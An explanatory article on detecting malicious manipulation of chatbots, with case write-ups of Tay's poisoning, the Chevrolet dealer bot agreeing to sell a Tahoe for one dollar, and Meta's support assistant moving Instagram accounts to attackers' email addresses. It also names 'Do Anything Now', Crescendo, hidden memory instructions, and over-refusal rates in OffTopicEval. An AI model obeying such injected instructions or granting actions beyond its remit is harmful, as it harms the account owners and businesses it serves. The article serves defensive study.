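# Detecting Malicious Manipulation of Chatbots by People and by Other Bots

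## What an off-script conversation is and when it points to an attack

Companies and public bodies use chatbots, programs that converse with people in ordinary language, to answer questions, take orders and, increasingly, change bookings and accounts for customers. Some people try to manipulate a chatbot into producing offensive text, revealing private data or taking an action it should not take. Other programs can attempt the same thing through the same chat window. Detecting manipulation means finding these few conversations among a very large number of harmless ones, often while they are still going on.

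An off-script interaction is a conversation, or part of one, that departs from what the chatbot's developers expect its users to say or do. Attacks often go off script, but some don't, and customers often go off script for innocent reasons. How strongly a departure suggests an attack depends on the chatbot, the kind of departure and how rare attacks are.

### How developers set the script

Before large language models, the script was close to literal. Developers listed the requests the bot could handle, anticipated different ways users might phrase them, and attached a reply or follow-up question to each. Microsoft's *Ensure your bot is reliable*, a training unit for developers, still starts from a clear definition of the actions the bot can perform. Input that matched nothing on the list triggered a stock apology or a transfer to a member of staff. The bot therefore registered almost every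 departure from the script as a failed match, even if no one was looking for attacks.

Current chatbots run on language models that can answer almost anything. The operator, the organisation that deploys the chatbot and can see its logs, sets the expected conversation in two ways. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. It also connects tools, which are functions the model can use to look up an order, send an email or change an account. (A language model that can act through tools is an agent.) A pizza chain, for example, might tell the model to discuss only the menu and current orders, and give it a menu lookup and an order form. Anyone who read that prompt and list of tools could guess fairly well what a normal conversation looks like, and the operator could soon correct the guess from the logs.

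None of this limits what the user can type. Developers can restrict what goes into a form or menu, but as Microsoft points out in *Basic concepts of AI security*, they can't do the same with a natural language interface without losing most of its use. The model also receives the operator's instructions and the user's words as one stream of text. Traditional software treats untrusted input as data, but an AI system can interpret text in the conversation, including hostile text, as instructions. Microsoft's newer advice on anticipating threats starts from this difference. A question that has nothing to do with pizza may get a fluent answer and leave no error in the log.

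Most of what attackers do with this freedom is either jailbreaking or prompt injection. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. The injection is indirect when the text is in a document, a web page or another bot's message, and the user may not know about it. The terms are used loosely, and Microsoft has used "jail breaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. The distinction still matters for detection because a user who coaxes forbidden instructions out of a model is the attacker, while a user whose assistant reads a malicious web page is the victim.

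### Tay

The best-known early case of users manipulating a chatbot together is Microsoft's Tay, released in March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a young American woman on Twitter and other social apps, for an audience aged 18 to 24. According to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter of a handbook on language model security, a post on the forum 4chan linked to Tay's account within hours of its release and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. The participants used a built-in "repeat after me" function, which made Tay echo whatever they typed. Because Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from its conversations, it later repeated some of the abuse unprompted.

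Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours. The company apologised, and the BBC's *Tay* attributed the episode to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the team had stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions and had expected more interaction to improve it.

Tay is hard to judge by whether users went off script, because Microsoft had built it to repeat phrases, and users who asked it to do so were using it as designed. The conversations were off-script because of what people asked Tay to repeat and how many of them did so at once. The O'Reilly chapter classes the attack as both prompt injection and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data that a model learns from. Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* also presents Tay as an early example of data poisoning. Data poisoning explains the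 lasting damage, since a bot that echoed abuse without learning from it would have stopped as soon as the users did.

### What Microsoft asked of developers in 2018 and 2019

In November 2018 Microsoft published *Responsible bots*, ten guidelines for developers of conversational AI. DevClass' *Microsoft chatbot guidelines aim to keep talk online, on pizza* noted that Lili Cheng, the vice president who announced them, mentioned Microsoft's assistants Cortana and Zo but not Tay. Still, the guideline on misuse fits Tay closely. Developers should keep a bot to a narrow purpose, so that a pizza-ordering bot does not engage on race, religion or politics. They should also use machine learning and keyword filters to detect offensive input, respond to it appropriately, and hand the conversation to a human when it exceeds the bot's competence.

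For the filtering, Microsoft offered developers its own offensive-text classifiers. A classifier is a model that gives a text or conversation a score or label, such as attack or benign. In a later training unit, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, Microsoft also advises developers to filter the bot's replies as well as users' messages, let users report misuse, watch any publicly accessible interface closely and never leave moderation entirely to bots. Microsoft acknowledges that giving a bot a narrow purpose reduces the chance of trouble but doesn't remove it. A larger gap is that most of the advice concerns openly offensive input, while a polite request for another customer's address would pass every one of those language filters.

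*Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft* (Microsoft, 2019) reports an early finding that a machine learning model mostly cannot tell an attacker's input from harmless data that happens to be anomalous, meaning unlike most of what the model has seen. Attacks are often anomalous, but so are a tourist's misspelt question and a complaint about a discontinued product. A system that measures only how unusual an input is will give all of these high scores and cannot identify which one came from an attacker.

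Microsoft also warned that attackers don't need to break into a learning system's dataset if they can freely contribute to it, and that malicious data gradually becomes trusted if it is correctly formatted and there is enough of it. This description could apply to Tay. Microsoft proposed keeping better records, so that engineers should be able to establish when a classifier made a decision, what data influenced it and whether that data deserved trust.

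Microsoft's announcement gave no measurements for these 2019 findings, which concerned machine learning in general and came some years before chatbots ran on today's language models. A classifier trained on labelled attacks can do better than a system that detects only anomalies. But the warning against treating an anomaly score as a measure of malice still applies.

In November of that year, four Microsoft engineers and researchers turned the concerns into questions for a security review. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) ask developers whether they have defined well-formed input for their model and what happens to input that does not fit. They also ask "What does trolling look like to your product/service?" and how the developers will handle data that is properly formatted but overtly biased. The questions about format and trolling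 need separate answers because a troll can submit properly formatted input. The paper's countermeasures include a minimum time between calls to a model, a cap on queries, and the removal of offending accounts. Marshall and colleagues also want an alert when several classifiers disagree sharply about an input, especially if such inputs come from one user or a small group.

### Where a signal can appear

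These countermeasures variously examine texts, query counts, and accounts. Signs of an attack on a chatbot can appear in five places.

The most obvious sign of an attack is the content of a message. Microsoft gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a widely copied text that instructs a model to drop its restrictions. A filter can recognise such a message without information about the sender or the rest of the conversation.

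Sometimes an attack can be recognised only from the course of the conversation. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which may look harmless alone. One such technique, Crescendo, leads the model towards forbidden material in small steps. Microsoft's standard filter checked for harmful intent in individual prompts, so the company had to change its software to deal with Crescendo.

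Timing and repetition matter when each message and conversation is ordinary. Marshall and colleagues describe model stealing, in which someone sends a model many individually legitimate queries and uses the answers to build a copy. The number of queries is suspicious, and their pace may be too.

The other party may also be someone the operator did not agree to serve. For example, a business partner given access to the operator's model for one purpose may put its own interface over the model and offer it to strangers for another, a risk that Marshall and colleagues also raise. The strangers' messages then arrive under the partner's genuine credentials.

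Finally, the operator of an agent can look at the actions requested. Microsoft (2026) describes a security check that examines the intent and destination of every action an agent is about to take with a tool, and allows or blocks it in real time. For example, a finance agent that files invoices might be about to send one to an address outside the company. That destination is wrong even if the message that led to the action looks innocent or didn't come from the user.

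### Unusual, malicious or automated

Three questions about a conversation are easy to confuse: whether it is unusual, whether it is malicious, and whether the other party is a bot. Any one of these can be true when the other two are not.

A conversation can go off script without being an attack. Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* describes an assistant that emails potential customers for Microsoft's own marketing team to find out whether they are interested in the company's products. The team foresaw that a student might write back for information with no intention of buying anything. Such a message is off script for a sales assistant, but it comes from a person who means no harm. The assistant flags the conversation to a member of staff, who can answer the student through the assistant. It also flags replies that are too long or complex for it to determine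 what the customer wants.

The same assistant is also an example of a harmless bot from the recipient's side. One of its emails might reach a company whose chatbot handles enquiries. That chatbot would then be corresponding with a program, but on a subject that salespeople write about every day, and there would be no attack to defend against.

Malice without the other two is hard to detect. A customer who falsely tells a shop's chatbot that a parcel never arrived writes the same sentences as an honest customer whose parcel is lost. The manipulation can also come from someone outside the conversation. Microsoft's researchers found that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. A reader who clicks on one makes an ordinary request for a summary, but unknowingly also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. They counted more than 50 such prompts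 from 31 companies in 14 industries. A filter that scans the full text might catch the added instruction, but a check on who the user is, or on what users normally ask for, would not.

Mixed cases are also common. In bot-to-bot triggering, one automated system's output causes another to act. This can happen by accident, in which case the exchange is unusual and automated but involves no attacker. The attack on Tay was unusual and malicious, and came from forum users who answered a call to action.

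An operator who treats odd or automated behavior as malicious will turn away harmless visitors like the student and the sales assistant. Checking only that visitors are human would have let in the forum users who set out to corrupt Tay.

### Recall, false positives and precision

Marshall and colleagues ask developers what a false positive looks like in their system and what consequences a false negative would have. Three measures make those questions precise for a chatbot. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real attacks.

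The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks. When attacks are rare, a detector can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, there are 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless conversations. A detector with 95% recall flags 95 of the attacks. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 harmless conversations. Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, so the precision is about 9%.

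The detector is good by most standards, yet ten out of eleven alarms are false. Harmless conversations outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so the 1% of harmless conversations it flags outnumber the 95% of attacks it catches. Better recall would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of only 9% at the same false positive rate. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms beside the 95 true ones and raise precision to about 49%.

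In general, if *a* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *ra* / (*ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

The table applies the formula to 100,000 conversations a day with a recall of 95%.

| Attacks | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
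| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A detector's precision therefore depends partly on how common attacks are in the conversations it checks. If a developer tests the detector from the first row on a collection in which half the conversations are attacks, its precision will be 99%. On a chatbot that few people attack, nearly all of the same detector's alerts will be false.

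The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. Suppose the 1% applies to each message and a customer has a harmless conversation of ten messages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that conversation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

Recall is the hardest quantity for an operator to check. Staff can estimate precision by reading a day's alarms, but the five missed attacks are somewhere among the 98,906 conversations that raised no alarm. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of those conversations to expect to find one. Testing with staged attacks takes less work, but the result holds only for attacks like the staged ones. It may not hold for an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the particular detector it faces.

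### What an operator can do with an alarm

An operator can respond by logging the conversation for later study, asking the user for proof of identity, slowing the exchange down, withdrawing some of the bot's tools, passing the conversation to a human, or blocking the user. These responses inconvenience harmless customers to very different degrees. Few customers will notice a log entry. The minimum time between calls that Marshall and colleagues recommend hardly affects a person typing, but it seriously hampers a program that has to try thousands of variations. If the operator withdraws the refund tool, the customer can still ask about a refund but will have to wait for it.

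If staff spent three minutes on each conversation passed to them, they would need about 55 hours to read the 1,094 daily alarms in the example. With the lower false positive rate, there would be 195 alarms, which would take less than 10 hours. At the higher rate, blocking on every alarm would shut out 999 innocent customers a day to stop 95 attackers.

A simple rule gives the precision an alarm needs. Let *b* be the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is true, *c* the harm that it does when the alarm is false, and *p* the precision. The response is worth making when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If blocking an innocent customer does as much harm as the average attack, blocking needs a precision above 50%. If a short delay does a hundredth of that harm and would stop the attack equally well, a precision of 1% is enough. More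 harmful responses therefore need higher precision. Microsoft could sensibly advise developers to apply language filters broadly at first, "erring on the side of caution", because needlessly censoring a swear word does very little harm. Where an agent could empty a bank account, even a doubtful alarm may justify holding the payment, because *b* is so large.

A mild response can also improve the evidence for a more severe one. Suppose that the operator asks all 1,094 flagged users for proof of identity, and that 95% of the harmless users supply it while 80% of the attackers cannot. About 50 harmless users and 76 attackers remain flagged, so precision rises from 9% to 60%. The gain depends on the kind of attack, because proof of identity only establishes who is writing, and a troll with a valid account will pass.

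Someone still has to decide whether off-script behaviour is malicious. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, tells analysts handling alerts about hidden instructions in Microsoft's Copilot assistant to identify the user and the action that triggered the alert before deciding whether the behaviour is malicious for their own organisation's bot.

Attackers can exploit the way a system responds to suspected attacks. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in a companion guide to ranking threats, warn that an attacker may bury administrators in false alarms that look just like real ones. Trolls may also use certain words until the system learns to ban them, which locks out legitimate users whose names match a banned word. Marshall and colleagues recommend limiting the number of alerts from a single source to reduce false alarms. This would restrain one busy account but do much less against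 a crowd like the one that targeted Tay.

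## A car dealer's chatbot and the detection of off-topic requests

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, got its chatbot to write computer code, recommend a Ford and agree to sell a new car for one dollar. The bot ran on ChatGPT and came from Fullpath, a company that sells marketing software to car dealers. Software that compared each message with the bot's job could have caught the coding requests easily. The one-dollar sale is harder to detect this way, because the bot was meant to discuss buying a Chevrolet.

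### The one-dollar Tahoe

Chris White, a software engineer, was browsing the dealer's cars when he noticed that the chatbot used ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, he decided to test how far the bot would stray from its subject. He got it to write a Python program and posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon. As the screenshots spread, many more people tried the bot. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* describes a long chat in which the bot appeared to recommend Ford's F-150 truck.

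Chris Bakke, another developer, told the bot to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, no matter how ridiculous the question was. He then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. The car's list price started at $58,195, according to VentureBeat. The dealership did not honour the deal.

In Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, recalls that the company first received an automated alert on the Sunday about an unusual number of visitors to a client's website. A few moments later, an employee shared a post about the prank. White had tested the chatbot the day before, so the alert came only after other people had joined in.

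Horwitz said the logs showed people trying for hours to manipulate the bot and failing far more often than they succeeded, but he published no counts. He also said the bot never disclosed confidential dealership data. He said normal shoppers asked what to do about a brake light or how to book a service. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) put the usual load at thousands of chats a day across all the dealers.

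The dealership removed the bot. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian tested Fullpath's bots at other dealers and found they refused every question that wasn't about cars, even when the testers tried to link it loosely to cars. Fullpath is unlikely to have trained a new model in that time, so it probably tightened the system prompt or added a filter.

### A similar case at Gap

In December 2025 the clothing retailer Gap had similar trouble with a chatbot from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The Information reported that Sierra apologised to Gap after a "bad actor" got the bot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

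Sierra said that the same actor had tried to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' bots. In EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra says its abuse detection stopped all the attempts except the one at Gap, where someone had misconfigured the guardrails. (A guardrail is a check, usually separate from the chatbot's own model, that blocks unwanted messages or replies.) If so, the detection method worked but wasn't set up properly on Gap's bot. Sierra also had an advantage over any single client because it could see someone trying one company after another, while Gap could see only some strange questions on its own site.

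### How software recognises an off-topic message

Suppose a visitor asks the car dealer's bot, "Can you write a Python script for a fluid flow problem?" Software can compare this message with the types of request the bot supports, with examples of good requests, or with the system prompt. The scores in the examples below are invented to show the arithmetic.

**Intent probabilities.** An intent is a type of request that a bot supports. Let the dealer's bot have four: reporting a fault, booking a service, searching the stock and asking a price. An intent classifier gives the message a score *z* for each one and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

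*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software flags the message as off-topic if the highest probability is below a threshold τ:

maxᵢ *p*ᵢ < τ

The words "fluid" and "problem" often appear in messages about faults, so the classifier might give the fault intent a score of 2. Booking a service might get 1, and the other two intents 0.5 each. The highest probability is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1.65 + 1.65), or 55%. With a threshold of 70%, the software flags the message. "My brake light is on, what do I do?" might get scores of 5, 2, 0 and 0. Its highest probability is 94%, so it passes.

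These probabilities compare the supported intents only with one another, so a message that fits every intent badly can still pass because it fits one of them better than the rest. For example, if the word "fluid" raised the fault score from 2 to 3, the highest probability would be 77%, and the bot would treat a programming question as a car fault.

**Distance from good requests.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The developer collects good requests and computes their embeddings *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. When a message with embedding *m* arrives, the software finds its distance from the nearest good request:

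*d* = 1 − maxₖ (*m* · *g*ₖ) / (|*m*| |*g*ₖ|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software flags the message if *d* exceeds a chosen limit δ.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. The brake-light question is (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), a request for a service appointment is (0.4, 0.9, 0.1), and the Python request is (0.3, 0.1, 0.9). The Python request has a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the brake-light question and 0.32 with the appointment request, so its distance from the nearest good request is 1 − 0.43, or 0.57. If δ is 0.4, the software flags the Python request. A question about an engine light, at (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), has a distance of only 0.04 and passes.

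This method needs no examples of off-topic messages, but its results depend on how well the good requests cover what customers ask. If those requests include no question about wheelchair access to the showroom, a customer who asks about it may be refused. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), whose method also learns a bot's scope from in-domain requests alone, warns that wrongful rejections may fall unevenly on different groups of users.

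In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) define an off-topic message as one that is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. They trained two kinds of model to detect them. A cross-encoder reads the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, while a bi-encoder computes a separate embedding for each and then classifies the pair. Both return a probability that the message is off-topic, and the operator chooses the probability at which the bot should refuse.

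The Python request should get a high probability of being off-topic with the dealer's system prompt and a low one with a programming tutor's. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model for each bot, because the description of the bot's job is part of the input. The method has little basis for flagging a request as off-topic if the system prompt allows conversation about anything.

### CLINC150

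Before 2019, most public datasets for testing intent classifiers contained only requests that fitted one of the listed intents. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark now known as CLINC150 to test how classifiers handle requests that fit none of the intents. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking and travel, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests.

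Larson and colleagues paid people online to write the requests. The researchers wanted out-of-scope requests that a real user might make, in the same style as the supported ones. Only about 69% of the requests that people wrote to be out of scope actually were. The test set contained 1,000 out-of-scope requests and 30 requests for each intent.

BERT, a language model that Larson and colleagues trained further on their data, was the best of the classifiers that used a probability threshold. It put 96.2% of the supported requests under the correct intent but recognised only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. The bot would therefore have treated 477 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests as supported. The false positive rate was at most 3.8%, because a supported request wrongly flagged as out of scope counts as an error.

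Larson and colleagues also trained the classifiers to recognise "out of scope" as a 151st intent. With 250 training examples of it, the best recall rose to 66%. A different classifier achieved this, with an accuracy of about 91% on supported requests. They cared more about recall than about false alarms, since a customer who is wrongly told "I can't help with that" can try again. None of the people who wrote the requests was trying to attack a bot, so the benchmark measures how well software recognises honest requests for something the bot doesn't do.

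### Newer guardrails

Chua and colleagues built their guardrail at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They wanted it to work before a chatbot had any users, so they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages. They trained their models on some of the pairs and tested several methods on 17,201 others. The last column of the table gives false positive rates calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming that half of the test messages were off-topic.

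| Method | Recall | Precision | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of message and system prompt | 42% | 97% | 1% |
| Nearest of six example messages | 63% | 94% | 4% |
| Cross-encoder before training | 93% | 53% | 82% |
| GPT-4o Mini asked to classify the message | 99% | 95% | 5% |
| Bi-encoder after training | 95% | 99% | 1% |
| Cross-encoder after training | 99% | 99% | 1% |

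Most of the difference came from training. Before training, the cross-encoder could detect only whether two texts meant the same thing, and a good question rarely means the same thing as a system prompt. Cosine similarity probably had low recall for a related reason, since Chua and colleagues compared messages with the system prompt rather than with a large set of good requests.

GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test messages, which makes the test easier than real use. The cross-encoder's recall fell slightly, to 94%, on messages written by Meta's Llama 3.1. GovTech has used the guardrail internally since September 2024, usually with the probability threshold for refusal set between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues worked mainly with single messages in English.

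Results on real users' messages are much weaker. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested an off-topic guardrail for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They took 250 harmless questions from its logs and had a language model write 250 off-topic ones. A second model tried to tell the artificial questions from the real ones, and the researchers used its reasons to improve the instructions for writing the next batch. They then trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on the 500 questions and tested it on 200 real ones, of which people had labelled 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic.

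The trained model had an accuracy of 76% and a macro F1 of 0.66. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic questions. With 46 off-topic and 154 on-topic questions in the test set, these results are possible only if the model caught 21 to 23 of the off-topic questions (a recall of 46–50%) and wrongly flagged 22 to 26 of the on-topic ones (a false positive rate of 14–17%).

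Other models did worse. Gemma without the training had an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of 0.44, the same as a detector that never flags anything. GPT-5.2, a much larger model from OpenAI, had a macro F1 of 0.45, and the same arithmetic suggests that it caught only about two of the 46 off-topic questions. Another language model had written GPT-5.2's instructions, which may have defined "off-topic" differently from the people who labelled the questions. The test used 200 questions from one bank's chatbot, so the results may not carry over to other bots. But they give a reason to doubt that a detector that scores 99% on artificial messages will score close to that on real ones.

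Many operators have no separate guardrail and rely on the chatbot's own model to refuse off-topic requests. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in this role, giving each the system prompts of 21 single-purpose bots. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the off-topic messages, which were exam questions. When a language model rewrote each question to look relevant to the bot's job while still asking for the same answer, the failure rate rose to 71%.

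Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions, the most in a comparison of six model families, but it also refused 27% of legitimate requests. Models that refused more of the disguised questions didn't always refuse more legitimate requests, though. The larger of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models refused 36% of the disguised questions while accepting 99% of legitimate requests, and Ministral, a smaller model from Mistral, refused only 6% of the disguised questions but 25% of legitimate requests. Llama 3.3 accepted nearly all legitimate requests and refused only 4% of the disguised questions. Adding a reminder of the system prompt raised Llama's overall score by 41 percentage points, so even operators who can't train a guardrail have a simple option to try.

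### Off-topic requests as evidence of an attack

Cisco's *AI security reference architectures*, a guide for developers, lists off-topic replies as an inadvertent harm, separate from deliberate abuse. But it also recommends keeping a chatbot on topic as a defence against prompt injection and jailbreaks. A bot that discusses only cars will refuse to help with a weapon, whether or not anyone recognises the request as malicious.

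Chua and colleagues measured this side effect by pairing harmful requests from existing test collections with randomly chosen system prompts. In the HarmBench collection, the trained cross-encoder flagged 83% of the requests and the bi-encoder flagged 99%. In JailbreakBench, which also contains harmless requests, they flagged 68% and 82% of the harmful ones. But harmless requests are usually off-topic for a random system prompt too, so these tests can't show that an off-topic flag distinguishes attackers from other users.

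People go off topic for many reasons. Larson and colleagues expected out-of-scope requests because most users don't fully know what a bot can do. Others ask out of curiosity, like White, or the reporter from The Information who asked the chatbot of Glean, a search software company, how much vodka to buy for a party.

Another group wants to use the model for free. In March 2026, people found that the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would answer coding questions. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer worked out how to send it messages from outside the website, and another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a coding tool. Chipotle then blocked this access. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) warned that such use could have cost the company significant sums, while a law professor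 told Gizmodo that it didn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, didn't consider it hacking and compared it to taking too many free cheese samples.

Finally, some people test a bot's limits before attempting something worse. Sierra's "bad actor" may have been one of them, although the reports don't show what the person wanted beyond embarrassing replies.

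The size of each group is unknown, because the studies above label messages by topic, not by the sender's motive, and neither Fullpath nor Sierra published counts. To interpret an off-topic flag, an operator would need to know how much more often attackers go off topic than other users do. If 60% of attackers and 5% of other users did, for example, the flag would multiply the odds of an attack by 12. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, the flag would raise the probability from 0.1% to only about 1.2%.

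That is far too low to justify blocking someone, but a polite refusal is appropriate whether the user is a confused customer, who learns what the bot can do, or someone who wants free code. The operator can also log the flag and watch whether the user keeps trying. A customer who asked the wrong bot has little reason to reword the question twenty times, whereas people in Fullpath's logs kept trying for hours. Persistence still doesn't prove malice, since someone who wants free code may also keep trying.

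White's harmless test came before the one-dollar deal at the dealership, but a different person, Bakke, got the deal, and watching White more closely would not have led Fullpath to him. However, the company could have learned on Saturday, before the crowd arrived, that its restrictions were not working if it had received an alert that the bot had answered a programming question.

An off-topic detector might well have missed Bakke. His instruction about how to end each reply was strange, but his offer was about the price of a Chevrolet, like many honest messages to a dealer. To catch the offer, Fullpath could have checked the bot's replies for any agreement to a price, or compared the price with the dealer's listed price.

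## Meta's account recovery assistant and attacks that stay on topic

In April and May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by posing as locked-out owners and asking Meta's AI support assistant to let them use a new email address. Meta later put the number of accounts at up to 20,225. Bakke had given the car dealer's bot a strange instruction before making his offer, but these requests were entirely ordinary and were for help the assistant was meant to provide. An operator could therefore have recognised the attack only from who was asking and what the assistant was about to do.

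### What the assistant could do

Meta had reason to want automated support, because recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with a ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) also said that the company's recovery systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations. Users could take a selfie video as further proof of identity.

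The worldwide launch followed in March. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. It could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to add such actions on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changes to contact information, and an agent that can change both an account's contact details and its password can change who controls the account.

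### How the takeovers worked

KrebsOnSecurity describes an attack shown in a video that pro-Iranian hackers released on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to make their internet traffic appear to come from near the account owner's home town. They then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to Paganini (2026), in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, the attacker gave the assistant the code and could then choose a new password. The news site TechCrunch confirmed that the code had reached the mailbox shown in the video.

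Entering the code showed only that the attacker could read email sent to an address the attacker had just supplied, so the attacker never needed access to the owner's mailbox.

Instagram sometimes required more proof. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that attackers apparently passed this check with faked videos of the owners, made from pictures on Instagram. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, did stop them. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* carries a correction saying that attackers could trigger password resets on accounts with two-factor authentication but couldn't take them over.

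The reported victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Someone also hacked the Obama White House's dormant account that weekend, but Meta disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Many attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars.

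### The dates, the count and Meta's response

Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. It lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, reports 37 people affected in that state. According to the letter, Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered.

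Meta called the Nebraska count an upper bound, because some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek reports the same qualification for the national filing. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* instead gives the figure as "at least 20,225". But Engadget cites reporting that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. If any of them used it before 17 April, Meta's count may leave out their victims.

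Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million residents. If the rest of the United States had the same rate of affected users, the national total would be about 6,700. The 20,225 affected users therefore probably include many people in other countries.

On 31 May, instructions began to spread across several Telegram channels, and security researchers posted about them on X. Meta says it discovered the takeovers that same day, which suggests its monitoring had missed them for about six weeks. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* brought the story to a wider audience.

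According to Meta's letter, the company disabled the tool that day, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links it had produced. It also required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts again and told their owners to reset their passwords. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The Maine filing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users.

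Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the problem was fixed, but The Next Web reported that more users lost their accounts the next day. Android Authority reported that some developers claimed Meta had removed only the "Get Support" button and left the underlying interface open. This claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's letter. Some of the later victims may have lost their accounts before the fix and only noticed afterward.

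### Why text filters would probably have passed the requests

404 Media quotes one attacker's request, which is short and polite, names the account and the new address, and promises to send the code. A customer who had changed jobs and lost a work mailbox might write the same thing. An intent classifier like the one described for the car dealer would have labelled the request as account recovery, and the request's embedding would lie very close to those of legitimate requests.

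A jailbreak filter would also have had little to detect, because the attacker didn't ask the model to ignore its instructions or adopt a role. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection.

As with an off-topic flag, the wording of a message is evidence of an attack only if attackers use it more often than honest users do. If 30% of attackers and 30% of honest users who have lost their mailboxes write this kind of message, receiving one does not change the odds of an attack. More training data or a larger model would not change that. The two groups' real messages may differ a little more, for instance because many attackers copied the same wording from Telegram. But a single copied message looks harmless, so someone would have to compare it with the others to notice the copying.

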